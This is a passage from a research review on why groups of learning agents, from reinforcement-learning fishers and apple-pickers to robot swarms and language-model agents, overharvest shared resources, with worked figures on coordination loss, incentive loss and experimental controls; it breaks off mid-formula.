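The signal was a counter that every agent could see. It cycled through a fixed set of values, usually as many as there were agents. It started at a random point in each episode and had no connection with the stock. Danassis and colleagues compare it to the day of the week for shepherds who graze their flocks on particular days.

Agents have trouble taking turns without a shared counter, because they all see similar catches and may all fish harder at once when catches are good. With the counter, an agent can learn to fish at some values and rest at others. In one run with four agents and M = 0.5, two agents fished when the counter showed 1 or 3, and the other two fished when it showed 2 or 4. Without the counter, four agents in the same fishery all fished at every step, at about 40 percent effort. In another run, two agents with a three-value counter took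 turns on the first two values and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover. This resembles the best strategy for a single owner, which is to switch between full effort and none, as Danassis and colleagues proved.

Agents that harvest in a more orderly pattern do not always catch more fish. With four agents and M = 0.5, the total harvest was only 4 percent higher with the signal, a difference that could easily be chance. The signal helped most where it kept a fishery from collapsing. Without it, eight agents at M = 0.4 depleted the stock after 11 steps and collected 4.7 in total. With it, the stock lasted 491 steps and they collected 160.

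Such cases account for most of the main result, an average gain of 258 percent in the total harvest. It is the mean across 44 settings with groups of 8 to 64 agents, and the four largest gains make up three quarters of the sum. The median gain is about 19 percent. In the scarcest fisheries the signal made almost no difference, because the agents emptied them within a few steps with or without it. Where fish were plentiful, it made little difference to groups of 8 and 16, but 64 agents still collected 59 percent more with it at M = 1.1.

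The counter helps even when its number of values differs from the number of agents. Danassis and colleagues gave 32 agents counters with 16, 23, 32, 41 and 48 values, and every counter raised the harvest by more than 250 percent on average at moderate levels of scarcity. The 48-value counter raised it most, by 474 percent, perhaps because it allowed more steps on which nearly all the agents rested.

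The learning algorithm mattered too. When the researchers replaced PPO with another common algorithm, DDPG, the agents depleted the stock in every setting, with or without the signal. The researchers suspect that PPO's limit on the size of each update helps prevent disastrous changes in behaviour. Some of the losses in the table may therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the number of agents.

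The signal didn't change what the agents were rewarded for, yet at M = 0.9 it raised the harvest of each of the 64 agents from 1.6 to 23.7. Individual rewards therefore can't explain all of the original loss, and at least part of it came from the agents' inability to coordinate.

This factor is only a rough measure of coordination loss. An exact one would require training the same agents with a team reward. A common signal can also make new arrangements stable among selfish agents. In such an arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium, each agent bases its action on the signal, and none can gain by deviating while the others follow the arrangement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a smaller incentive loss. The signal also left most of the problem unsolved in large groups. With 64 agents, each collected 23.7, only a fifth of what it could have.

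### Why the collapse is abrupt

How fast a small stock grows explains why one model declines gradually and the other breaks down. In the Great Fish War, the growth factor rises without limit as the stock shrinks. However large a share the agents take, growth replaces it at some low stock level, so each new agent lowers the stock but never to zero.

In the fishery of Danassis and colleagues, the stock can grow by a factor of at most e^r per step. With r = 1, a small stock can recover from losing up to 63 percent at each step. Twelve agents at full effort take 60 percent and thirteen take 65 percent, so the thirteenth pushes the catch past this limit. The stock then shrinks at every step because it can't grow fast enough to replace what is caught. Once it reaches zero, it can't regrow, and the group loses all later harvests. A slight change in behaviour near the limit can therefore mean 500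 steps of fishing instead of 50.

The agents may get little warning that they are near the limit, because the group's first catch from a full stock keeps growing as more agents join. In the fishery with S = 10, nine agents can fish at full effort forever, and together they take 4.5 on the first step. Thirteen agents take 6.5 on the first step, even though they can't sustain full effort. An agent that has learned mostly from the early part of an episode would have good reason to keep its effort high.

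Commons Harvest has a harsher growth rule, because its apples regrow more slowly as the stock shrinks. A picking rate that a full patch can support may therefore be too fast once the patch has lost a few apples, and each further loss widens the gap between picking and regrowth. One more agent can be enough to start this decline, which fits a collapse that researchers have seen between groups of four and five. Agents that stop in time can still save the patch, although it recovers slowly at first.

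## How independent learners come to overharvest

An agent can learn to overharvest without knowing how apples regrow, or even that other agents exist. It only has to learn that picking an apple brings more reward, on average, than leaving it. In a group, this is true of many apples that the group would do better to leave.

### What one apple is worth

Suppose that an empty site in the 2017 version of Commons Harvest has three uneaten apples nearby, and an agent picks one of them. The site's chance of regrowth falls from 0.05 to 0.01 per step, so it produces 0.04 fewer apples per step on average. If that loss were permanent, it would be equivalent to losing 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4 apples now, given the agents' discount factor of 0.99.

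Picking the apple gains 1 apple now and loses 4 later. A lone agent would bear the whole loss, so it does better to wait. One of five equally quick agents would have collected only a fifth of the later apples, so it gains 1 by picking and loses only 0.8, even though the group loses 4. With four agents, the picker's gain and loss are equal.

Under the 2017 regrowth rule, the loss depends on how many apples are left:

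| Apples near the empty site, before and after | Apples lost over 100 steps | Smallest group in which picking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 |

The zeros understate the harm of picking, because each of those picks brings the site closer to a harmful one. In the last row, a lone agent breaks even by taking the last apple, but an agent that shares the site with at least one other gains more than it loses by taking it.

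This is only a rough illustration. It ignores the fact that a site holds at most one apple and produces nothing more until somebody picks it, so the true loss is smaller. It also ignores the new apple that may grow where the picked one was. But one apple can count towards regrowth at up to twelve sites around it, so picking it may slow regrowth at several of them at once. The table therefore can't predict the group size at which a real orchard collapses.

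### How an agent learns to pick it

The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained never made this calculation. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total discounted reward that follows each action in each situation. After an action brings a reward r and a new view of the orchard, the agent moves its estimate for that action a little towards

r + γ × (the highest Q in the new view)

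Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it acts at random to discover alternatives. The share of random actions fell from 100 percent to 10 percent during training. There are far too many possible views to list, so each agent had a small neural network that computed the estimates from what it saw.

When an agent picks the apple in the example, it receives the reward of 1 immediately and uses it to update its estimate for picking. The loss of 0.8 of an apple is spread over the next hundred steps and mixed with random variation in regrowth and the effects of the other agents' actions. Over many trials, the estimate for picking ends up higher, so the agent picks more often. The other four agents learn to do the same. Willis and colleagues observed in their own version of the game that overharvesting raises an agent's reward at first but leaves all the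 agents worse off once the others follow.

Agents may also overharvest when restraint would earn them more reward, because they never learn to connect a shortage with their earlier picking. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call this the problem of temporal credit assignment. They trained five agents in an orchard where agents could fine each other, and gave some of them an extra penalty whenever others had recently collected more than they had. Those agents fined the overharvesters, and the apples lasted longer. The benefit disappeared when the penalty came later than the overharvesting. So some overharvesting may come from agents misjudging their own interest, and a better learning algorithm could reduce it without any change in rewards.

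### The experiment of 2017

Earlier the same year, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that independent Q-learners competing for the same fruit could come into conflict. Perolat and colleagues applied the approach to larger groups and to a stock that the agents could destroy. They tracked four measures, since one can learn little about the state of the group from an individual agent's reward.

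| Measure | Definition | Example with 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total harvest divided by the number of steps | 2 if the group collects 2,000 apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all collect the same, 1/12 if one agent collects everything |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 if they pick at an even pace, less if they strip the orchard early |
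| Peace | Average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody fires the beam at anyone |

As a control, the researchers trained one agent alone on a small map, where even an agent moving at random sometimes picked every apple. Its harvest rose steadily during training, which shows that the algorithm can learn restraint when one agent bears the whole loss from overharvesting. The groups trained on a larger map, which the researchers designed so that one agent could not strip it but several easily could. Because both the map and the number of agents differ, the comparison can't isolate how much each added agent reduces the harvest. Later experiments varied only the number of agents.

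### Abundance, collapse and recovery

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the orchard stayed full. The agents at first moved at random and picked whatever apples they came across, slowly enough for regrowth to keep up. The total harvest was already close to its eventual peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also learned not to fire the beam, because aiming takes time and removing a rival gains an agent nothing when there are enough apples for everyone.

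From about episode 900, the group stripped the orchard in every episode. The agents had become so good at finding and picking apples that they left no time for regrowth. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 because agents were fighting. Scarcity had made the beam useful, since an agent that used it to remove a rival could take an apple the rival would have taken. Agents first learned to tag each other when apples were very scarce, and later did so even when more apples were left. As the fighting spread, the total harvest and the sustainability measure rose to slightly above their original levels.

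Tagging helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, twelve agents land 160 hits, each of which takes an agent out of play for 25 steps. Together they lose 4,000 of their 12,000 turns, so the orchard supports only eight harvesters on average. Agents don't need to value the orchard to do this, because getting the next apple is enough reward for tagging a rival.

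Perolat and colleagues also trained a group without the beam. Its sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This supports their explanation, although the beam may also have helped by keeping agents away from each other's patches. Even with the beam, after thousands of episodes of training, the group collected only slightly more than it had by moving at random.

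### Territory and inequality

In another run, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and to harvest it sustainably. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the orchard. The armed agent moved around less than the others but collected more apples. In its guarded area, as in Lloyd's enclosed field, the harvester benefits from its own restraint. Fishing communities have divided up waters in a similar way, and people playing a comparable game in the laboratory have also divided up territory.

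When all twelve agents had the beam, the walls affected how evenly they divided the apples. The researchers compared maps with the same arrangement of apples but different walls. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took far more than the others. The others eventually caught up on that map, but not on another where one region had denser and so faster-growing apples. Where regions had more entrances, or no walls at all, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

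Exclusion can therefore protect part of the stock while leaving most of the agents with very little.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

To study the incentives that training had produced, the researchers used Schelling diagrams, which plot the payoffs to a cooperator and to a defector against the number of others who cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling drew such plots for choices between two options where a person's payoff depends only on how many others choose each one. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, although one said that nobody would mind a rule requiring helmets.

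In the fishery with ten agents and K = 100, for example, a cooperator puts in 5 units of effort, the best level for the group, and a defector puts in 9.1, the level of the selfish equilibrium.

| Other agents who cooperate | Catch of a cooperator | Catch of a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 1.89 | 3.06 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 4.17 |

A defector catches more than a cooperator however many of the others cooperate, so each agent does better by defecting. But ten cooperators catch 2.50 each and ten defectors only 0.83, which makes this a social dilemma. The defector's advantage grows as more of the others cooperate, so the temptation to defect is greatest when everyone else cooperates.

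Schelling paid particular attention to the smallest group of cooperators that does better than if everyone defected. In this fishery that group has two members, who catch 0.86 each while the other eight overfish, though either could get 1.20 by defecting again. He suggested that in whaling the number of whalers outside such a group probably matters more than the number inside it, because if enough of them hunt without limit, the others can't gain by holding back, however many they are. Newcomers who ignore an agreement can therefore remove the benefit of keeping it.

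Researchers can't calculate these lines for a game like Commons Harvest, so they train or instruct agents to play each role. Hughes and colleagues prevented some of their agents from picking apples in sparse areas and compared their rewards with those of unrestricted agents. The results met their definition of a social dilemma. Agents earned more when all cooperated than when all defected, and more than a lone cooperator earned among defectors. The definition also requires that an agent earn more reward by defecting than by cooperating, either when few others cooperate, which they call fear, or when many do, which they call greed. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports the same kind of test with language-model agents, some told to care about the group and others only about their own score.

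Perolat and colleagues compared the rewards of agents that tagged others with the beam and agents that did not. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more reward by tagging, however many others refrained, so in equilibrium everyone would tag. But the average reward was highest when seven of the agents refrained. Tagging had saved the orchard, but the agents had an incentive to tag more than was good for the group.

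The diagram looked different after 500 episodes because the agents had changed, although the rules of the game had not. Each additional agent that gave up tagging now lowered the rewards of all the others.

### A moving target

Because the other agents are part of agent i's environment, the chance that the orchard goes from state s to state s′ after agent i takes action aᵢ is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × (chance that the others choose a₋ᵢ)

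where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents and the sum covers every combination of them. P contains the rules of the game and stays fixed. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the second factor depends on the others' policies, so Pᵢ changes whenever they learn.

Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), most of what researchers know about a single learner no longer holds when several learn at once. The survey sorts learning methods by how they deal with this problem. Independent learners belong to the simplest category, methods that ignore it.

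Early in training, an agent that leaves an apple in the orchard has a fair chance of collecting what regrows, because the other agents are still wandering about. A thousand episodes later, the others collect it first, so leaving an apple is no longer the right choice, even if the agent sees the same arrangement of apples as before. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that this effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

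Agents overfish even in the static fishery, where nobody learns, so a tragedy doesn't require a moving target. The moving target does affect the path that learners take, including whether they escape after a collapse.

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-learning, though in only one run. When they switched to PPO, the agents overharvested and never recovered, even after long training and with various settings. The researchers suggest that PPO may get stuck because it learns only from what the agents are doing now. Once everyone is greedy, the agents no longer see a full orchard, so they can't learn what restraint would bring. Deep Q-learning also learns from stored experience, some of which may date from before the collapse. PPO isn't worse in general, since it preserved fish stocks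 that another algorithm, DDPG, depleted. But its failure to recover here means that learning by trial and error is not enough reason to expect recovery.

Learning alongside another learner can sometimes favour cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied two Q-learners in a game where defecting always gives a higher reward. If the agents rarely explore and start with similar, optimistic estimates, they may still cooperate most of the time. When defecting starts to look better, both switch to it, its value drops because the other agent is now defecting too, and both return to cooperating. The pattern disappears when the agents explore enough. Restraint among learning agents therefore doesn't prove that restraint is in their interest, because they may have tested the alternative too little.

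### A limit on group size

Geng and colleagues also found a case in which cooperation is beneficial, but only in small groups. In their game, k agents each choose whether to contribute an amount c. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor r and divides the result equally among all k. The factor is r_A in a prosperous state and a lower r_B in a degraded state. The chance of falling into the degraded state equals the fraction of agents that defect, and the group returns to prosperity only after a step in which everyone contributes.

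An agent that contributes in the prosperous state gets back r_A × c/k, so it gives up c(1 − r_A/k) for now. If it defects while the others contribute, it raises the chance of degradation by 1/k. A step in the degraded state costs it c(r_A − r_B), discounted by γ because it comes one step later. Contributing pays if the immediate sacrifice is smaller than the expected later loss:

c(1 − r_A/k) < γc(r_A − r_B)/k

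which simplifies to

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 4.4, so cooperation can last in groups of up to four. The rule also requires γ(r_A − r_B) to be at least 1, so that contributing is worthwhile in the degraded state too. In simulations with these values, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

The reason for the limit is the same as for the apple. The result guarantees only that Q-learners already close to full cooperation will stay there. Learners that start out defecting, as the simulated agents did, may need a run of chance fluctuations to reach that point.

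### When skill lowers the harvest

A lone agent that gets better at finding and picking apples can always use the skill sparingly, so learning raises its harvest. In a group, the same skill can lower everyone's harvest. In the fishery with K = 100, ten agents that can each manage only 2 units of effort put in 20 units and catch 16 in total. If practice raises each agent's limit to 5 units, the total catch rises to 25, but if it raises the limit to 8, the catch drops back to 16. Each agent still gains by using all the effort it can, given what the others do, so the higher limit looks like an improvement to each agent even when it reduces the total catch.

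In a commons, reward is a poor guide to how well agents are learning. A falling reward in single-agent training usually means that learning has gone wrong, but Perolat and colleagues found that rewards in the orchard fell between episodes 900 and 1,500 because the agents had learned "too well" how to pick apples.

Evolution can produce a similar sequence without any rewards. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, put thousands of simulated foragers into an extended version of the same orchard, which never reset. Foragers that ate enough reproduced, and their offspring inherited slightly altered neural networks. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, the population grew until it had nearly wiped out the food. Foragers that ate more sparingly then appeared. Of 50 late foragers tested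 alone, 9 held back when food was plentiful, staying beside it while it spread. When the researchers let the foragers reproduce during the test, consumption per forager rose as newcomers appeared and later slowed again. Three of the five runs ended in collapse, so restraint did not reliably evolve in time.

More capable agents don't always do worse, even with selfish rewards. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents with small language models compete for a resource that only a limited number could use at once. When fewer than about half of them could use it, groups that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple agents that tried to use it with a fixed probability. When more than half could use it, the learning groups with a mix of models almost never overloaded it. The comparison under scarcity favours the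 simple agents somewhat, because their probability was set to the capacity divided by the number of agents, while the learners knew neither number. The resource was also the same size every round, so overloading it didn't deplete it.

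## Experiments that vary the number of agents, and what they isolate

Willis and colleagues kept the orchard the same and added agents one at a time, whereas Perolat and colleagues gave their group a larger map than their lone agent.

### One orchard, one to seven agents

The orchard had four large patches of apples and two small ones, and each episode lasted 2,000 steps. Each agent trained its own neural network with PPO, and its reward was the number of apples it picked. The researchers first trained one agent for 9,000 episodes. They then added a second, trained both for another 9,000, and continued in the same way up to seven. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

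The total harvest was highest with one agent, so each member of a pair collected on average less than half of what the lone agent did, and each member of a group of four less than a quarter. The total stayed high in all five runs with two, three and four agents, but collapsed with five, six and seven because the larger groups quickly ate every apple and nothing could regrow. Dividing the harvest among more agents can therefore explain most of the fall in what each one collected up to four agents, but not from five onwards, when there was much less to divide.

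Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to incentives. Each agent bears a quarter of the later loss in a group of four but a fifth in a group of five, and they think a fifth was small enough to tempt the agents.

However, a rough calculation shows nothing special about a group of five. With the regrowth chances of the *Melting Pot* version, the arithmetic used for the 2017 game shows that taking one of three apples near an empty site loses the group the equivalent of 2 apples, so an agent already gains by picking in a group of three.

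Adding a fifth agent also raised the maximum picking rate by 25 percent, possibly above the rate at which the patches regrow. And while four agents could each keep mostly to their own large patch, a fifth would have to share. We can't tell from the total harvest alone which of these changes mattered most.

The order of training may also have contributed to the collapse in the groups of six and seven, because they began with agents that had already learned to strip the orchard in a group of five. To check this, Willis and colleagues put together seven agents that had only trained alone. With individual rewards, these agents also failed to reach a cooperative outcome. The collapse at seven therefore doesn't depend on earlier training in the smaller groups, but this check doesn't show whether the same is true at five and six.

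Even two agents can overharvest in some versions of the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports a two-agent test in which agents could stun each other. When both left each other alone and sometimes waited for regrowth, each earned about 0.3 per step. When both stunned each other and stripped the orchard, each earned about 0.06, or roughly four fifths less. These figures don't show which behaviour a pair would learn, so the dilemma may exist even in groups small enough that learning agents avoid it.

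### When the resource grows with the group

In Clean Up, the total harvest rose as agents joined because Willis and colleagues multiplied the growth of apples and pollution by n/7 for a group of n agents. Going from six agents to seven speeds up apple growth by 17 percent, and the total harvest must rise by the same proportion to keep each agent's harvest unchanged.

In a recorded episode, seven trained agents neglected the river. Three cleaned it at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and went back only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing.

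The lone agent in this game had also been trained beforehand. If the river is very dirty, an agent has to clean for many steps before any apples grow, and it may never discover that cleaning helps. The researchers therefore first trained agents in a river whose pollution could not exceed 40 percent, where any cleaning brings some apples, and began the sweep with the best of them.

In the mushroom game, which was run with up to five agents, the total also rose with each added agent, because a larger group eats more mushrooms and eating them makes more grow. In Guo and colleagues' version of the game, eating a red mushroom, which rewards only the eater, produces 0.25 new mushrooms on average. A green one, which rewards everyone, produces 0.65, and a blue one, which rewards everyone except the eater, produces 1.25. An agent can't move for 10 to 20 steps after eating, which limits how much it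 can eat on its own.

The number of agents also changes the rewards in this game. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split equally among all the agents. The eater of a green mushroom therefore gets 2 when alone, 1 in a pair and 0.4 in a group of five. Willis and colleagues found that agents trained in a group of five from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, although each would have earned more in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that started alone learned to eat green mushrooms while these gave the larger immediate reward, and kept eating them as the group grew. The high total in the group of five was therefore partly a result of the training order.

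Whether the total harvest rises or falls as agents are added depends first on whether the resource grows with the group. However, increasing the resource to match the group removes only the shortage. In the fishery studied by Danassis and colleagues, the resource grew with the number of agents, but the harvest per agent still fell.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) analysed several populations that draw on one environment, each with its own decision-maker. In equilibrium the resource shrinks as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never runs out.

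### Splitting the fall into its parts

In the equation from the first section, dilution is a factor of 7 for the seven agents in Commons Harvest. There is also some coordination loss, since the seven together collected less than one agent alone, even with what amounted to a team reward. With individual rewards they collected far less still, and that further drop is the incentive loss.

Guo and colleagues provide numbers for the incentive loss. They trained seven agents under both rewards on three maps of the same game.

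| Map | Total harvest, individual reward | Total harvest, team reward | Incentive factor | Apples left, individual reward | Apples left, team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open orchard | 67 | 420 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

In the open orchard, individual rewards cut the total harvest by a factor of 6.3, almost as much as dividing it among seven agents reduces each agent's share. Together, these reductions leave each agent with at most 1/44 of the best total, before counting any coordination loss. The agents with individual rewards left almost no apples on the map, so their harvest was small because they stripped the orchard rather than because they left apples unpicked.

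These factors depend on how well the comparison team performs. Guo and colleagues also trained altruistic agents by a different method, which penalises an agent when it receives too much of the reward and the others too little. In the open orchard these agents collected only 255 apples and left 38 on the map, because they sometimes held back so that others could pick. If they were the comparison team, the incentive loss would appear to be a factor of 3.8 instead of 6.3, even though the selfish agents' behaviour was the same.

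In Clean Up, seven agents collected 970 apples with a team reward, but 1,780 when each counted another agent's reward half as much as its own. Poor learning under the team reward therefore kept the group at least 45 percent below what it could have collected.

The opposite error can occur when individually rewarded agents fail to learn what is good for themselves, because the equation then counts their mistakes as incentive loss. In the mushroom game, Guo and colleagues measured totals of 232 with individual rewards and 398 with a team reward, which gives an incentive factor of 0.58. But much of this apparent incentive loss is probably a failure to learn, because even selfish agents would do better by eating green mushrooms. The error is likely to be smaller in Commons Harvest, because Willis and colleagues found that an agent always gained by defecting in that game.

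### Crowding without a dilemma

A group can become less efficient with every new member even when no member is selfish. In 2002 Lerman and Galstyan modelled robots that search an arena for pucks and carry them to a home area. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* sets out the model. At any moment a robot is searching, carrying a puck home, or avoiding another robot, and it does no useful work while avoiding one.

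A trip home that would take 16 seconds without collisions takes

16 × (1 + 0.08 × 3 × N) seconds

in a group of N robots. Here 0.08 is the rate at which a robot on its way home meets each of the others, and 3 is the number of seconds it loses each time. The trip takes 35 seconds with five robots and 54 with ten. In simulations the delays grew even faster, because a robot that dodged one neighbour often ran into the next, so the researchers let the time lost per encounter increase with N.

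The model was compared with simulations in which one to ten robots collected twenty pucks. As robots were added, the time to collect all the pucks first fell and then rose. Each added robot lowered the efficiency per robot, even while the group was still getting faster. If the robots never met, N of them would finish in 1/N of the time one robot needs, and each would work as fast as it does alone. Nearly all of the drop in efficiency is therefore coordination loss.

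The layout of the arena matters a great deal. The same work describes experiments by Sugawara and colleagues in which N robots that didn't signal to each other finished in about 1/N of the time one robot took. Their home area was in the middle of the arena, while Lerman and Galstyan put theirs at the edge, where returning robots crowd together more.

Performance can change suddenly at a particular group size even when no agent is selfish. Ijspeert and colleagues had groups of two to six robots pull four sticks out of the ground. Each stick took two robots, so the first to find it lifted it halfway and waited for help. With fewer robots than sticks, waiting indefinitely stopped the work, because eventually every robot was holding a stick. With more robots than sticks, at least one robot was always free to help, and waiting indefinitely worked best.

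*Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that travel to random points in a square arena and stop when another robot is in front of them. The robots turn at random angles, which helps them escape from jams but lengthens every trip. For the simulated arena, with random turns of typically about 57 degrees, the paper's formulas give a trip time of about 50 seconds for a lone robot and about 63 seconds for each of 30 robots. With a few more robots, the formulas predict that one large jam traps nearly all of them and the group's output abruptly drops almost to zero. The approximation exaggerates how hard it is to leave a jam, so the true number of robots at which this happens is probably higher. In tests with real robots, the number of trips completed per second also rose and then fell as the arena filled up.

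The shape of the decline can't reveal its cause either. Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, describe swarms that get in each other's way with a formula from computer science:

performance = N/(1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

where α stands for competition over shared resources, such as space, and β for the cost of staying coordinated. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, ten robots achieve 4.3 times as much as one, but twenty achieve only 3.5 times as much. Dividing by N gives the performance per robot, which in a large group is close to 1/(βN²). The catch per agent in the selfish fishery also falls as 1/N², so an experimenter who finds this pattern has not shown that there is a tragedy. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) likewise fits one general curve of cooperation and interference to Lerman and Galstyan's results and to quite different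 swarm tasks.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), larger groups of language-model agents foraged worse, probably because of congestion. But in a task where agents had to combine their strength to move something, sixteen did better than eight.

### What a sound test needs

An experiment that shows only a falling harvest per agent does not rule out any of these explanations. Six controls would distinguish them, and no experiment described so far has used all six.

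1. The experimenter should vary the number of agents twice, once with a fixed resource and once with a resource that grows in proportion. The first version includes dilution and scarcity, and the second removes them. Willis and colleagues used a fixed resource in Commons Harvest and a growing one in Clean Up, but did not try both in the same game. In a grid world the map should grow too. Otherwise the agents become more crowded even though there are enough apples for all.

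2. Every group size needs a second group with a team reward. Willis and colleagues made this comparison only at the largest size in each game, and Guo and colleagues only at each game's standard size. (They did run groups of 20, but only to measure computing speed, with agents that acted at random.) These results therefore show that incentive loss is large with seven agents, but not how it grows from two to seven.

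3. A single controller that directs all the agents would give a better estimate of the best total. It is hard to train, because if each of seven agents has eight possible actions, the controller has to choose among about two million combinations at every step. The lone agent's harvest is a cheaper substitute, but it is only a minimum. For robots the comparison is easier. Liu and colleagues tested a central planner that plots the robots' routes one after another, and its best result was about three times that of the better of their two local rules. In a nearly empty arena the two performed about equally well, so the coordination loss came with the crowding.

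4. A Schelling diagram shows whether agents gain by defecting at all. It should use several sets of trained agents, because the result can depend on which ones play the two roles. For seven agents in Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that an agent always did better by defecting. In their open orchard, Guo and colleagues found that an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, and gained by defecting only if some of the others defected. In the first case every agent is tempted to cheat, while in the second the agents mainly need to be able to rely on each other. Guo and colleagues also found that a single defector was enough to do severe damage, because it took the last apple in each patch. If so, a larger group is at greater risk simply because it is more likely to contain one.

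5. A sudden collapse calls for many seeds. Five good runs out of five with four agents sound convincing, but if 45 percent of such groups collapsed, five good runs in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Averages also mislead near the threshold. When Willis and colleagues had seven agents share part of their rewards, one setting gave an average of 208 apples with a standard deviation of 231. That spread suggests that some runs collapsed while others did well, so the average may describe none of them.

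6. The experimenter should tune the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, separately for each group size. Willis and colleagues tuned theirs on one agent, which may have favoured the lone agent in the comparison. They had a good reason, since the settings that earn a lone agent the most reward are clearly the best, while in a group with individual rewards a high total may only mean that the agents have not yet learned to overharvest. Tuning each group under a team reward, and then using the same settings with individual rewards, would avoid most of this problem. The robots in crowded arenas show how much tuning can matter. The amount of random turning that works best increases with the number of robots, so a setting chosen for a small group can leave a large one stuck in a jam.

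## Language-model agents drawing on a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a large language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double every month, so together they can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the models tested exhausted the lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, within two months. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in only 53 percent of runs.

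Newer models still have trouble sharing a resource. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models in a version of the game where each agent needed 7 tons a month to stay in, and the lake could supply 10. Groups reached the end without anyone starving in 52.5 percent of runs, or 75 percent if the agents could vote on binding rules.

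Most of these agents do not learn during the test, although Johnson's seven small models did adjust to reward between rounds. In the others, the model's weights, the numbers set by its training, stay fixed, but an agent can still respond to what it reads about earlier rounds. Its motives come from its instructions and earlier training, and a good catch does not reinforce anything unless researchers train the model further, for instance on a team's total reward. If larger groups of these fixed models also do worse, the slow drift into overharvesting seen in the orchard can't be the reason.

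### Strategies in groups of 4 to 256

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied large groups without having to query a model in every round. They gave a model the rules of a game, asked it for a strategy in plain English, and then had the same model turn the strategy into a short program that played the game. The researchers used three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

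Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". Each program could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and could not send messages.

The common-pool game lasts 20 rounds. If the stock is S and the group has n agents, an agent either holds back and takes S/(2n) or takes S/n. If x is what remains, then

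next stock = x + 2x(1 − x/k), up to a maximum of k

where k is the capacity. If everyone holds back, the group takes half of a full stock and it grows back completely. If everyone takes the larger amount, nothing is left and the stock never recovers. The researchers set k to 4n, so larger groups had a proportionally larger resource and dilution played no part.

Under this rule, if a share c of the agents always holds back and the rest never do, a small stock multiplies by 1.5c each round. It therefore dies out unless more than two thirds of the agents hold back. This allows at most one agent that never holds back in a group of four, and at most 21 in a group of 64.

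The researchers first tried every mix of selfish and collective strategies from the same model, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare efficiency, which is 0 for the lowest possible total reward and 100 percent for the highest. In the common-pool game, all-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size, while groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew, which resembles incentive loss. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix, but a group of 64 collective ones reached only 50 percent. Selfish instructions can't explain this part of the loss, because none of those 64 agents had them.

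### What happens when users copy each other

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user chose a model and an attitude, and the assistant played four games per generation in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with one other user and copied that user's choices with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d))

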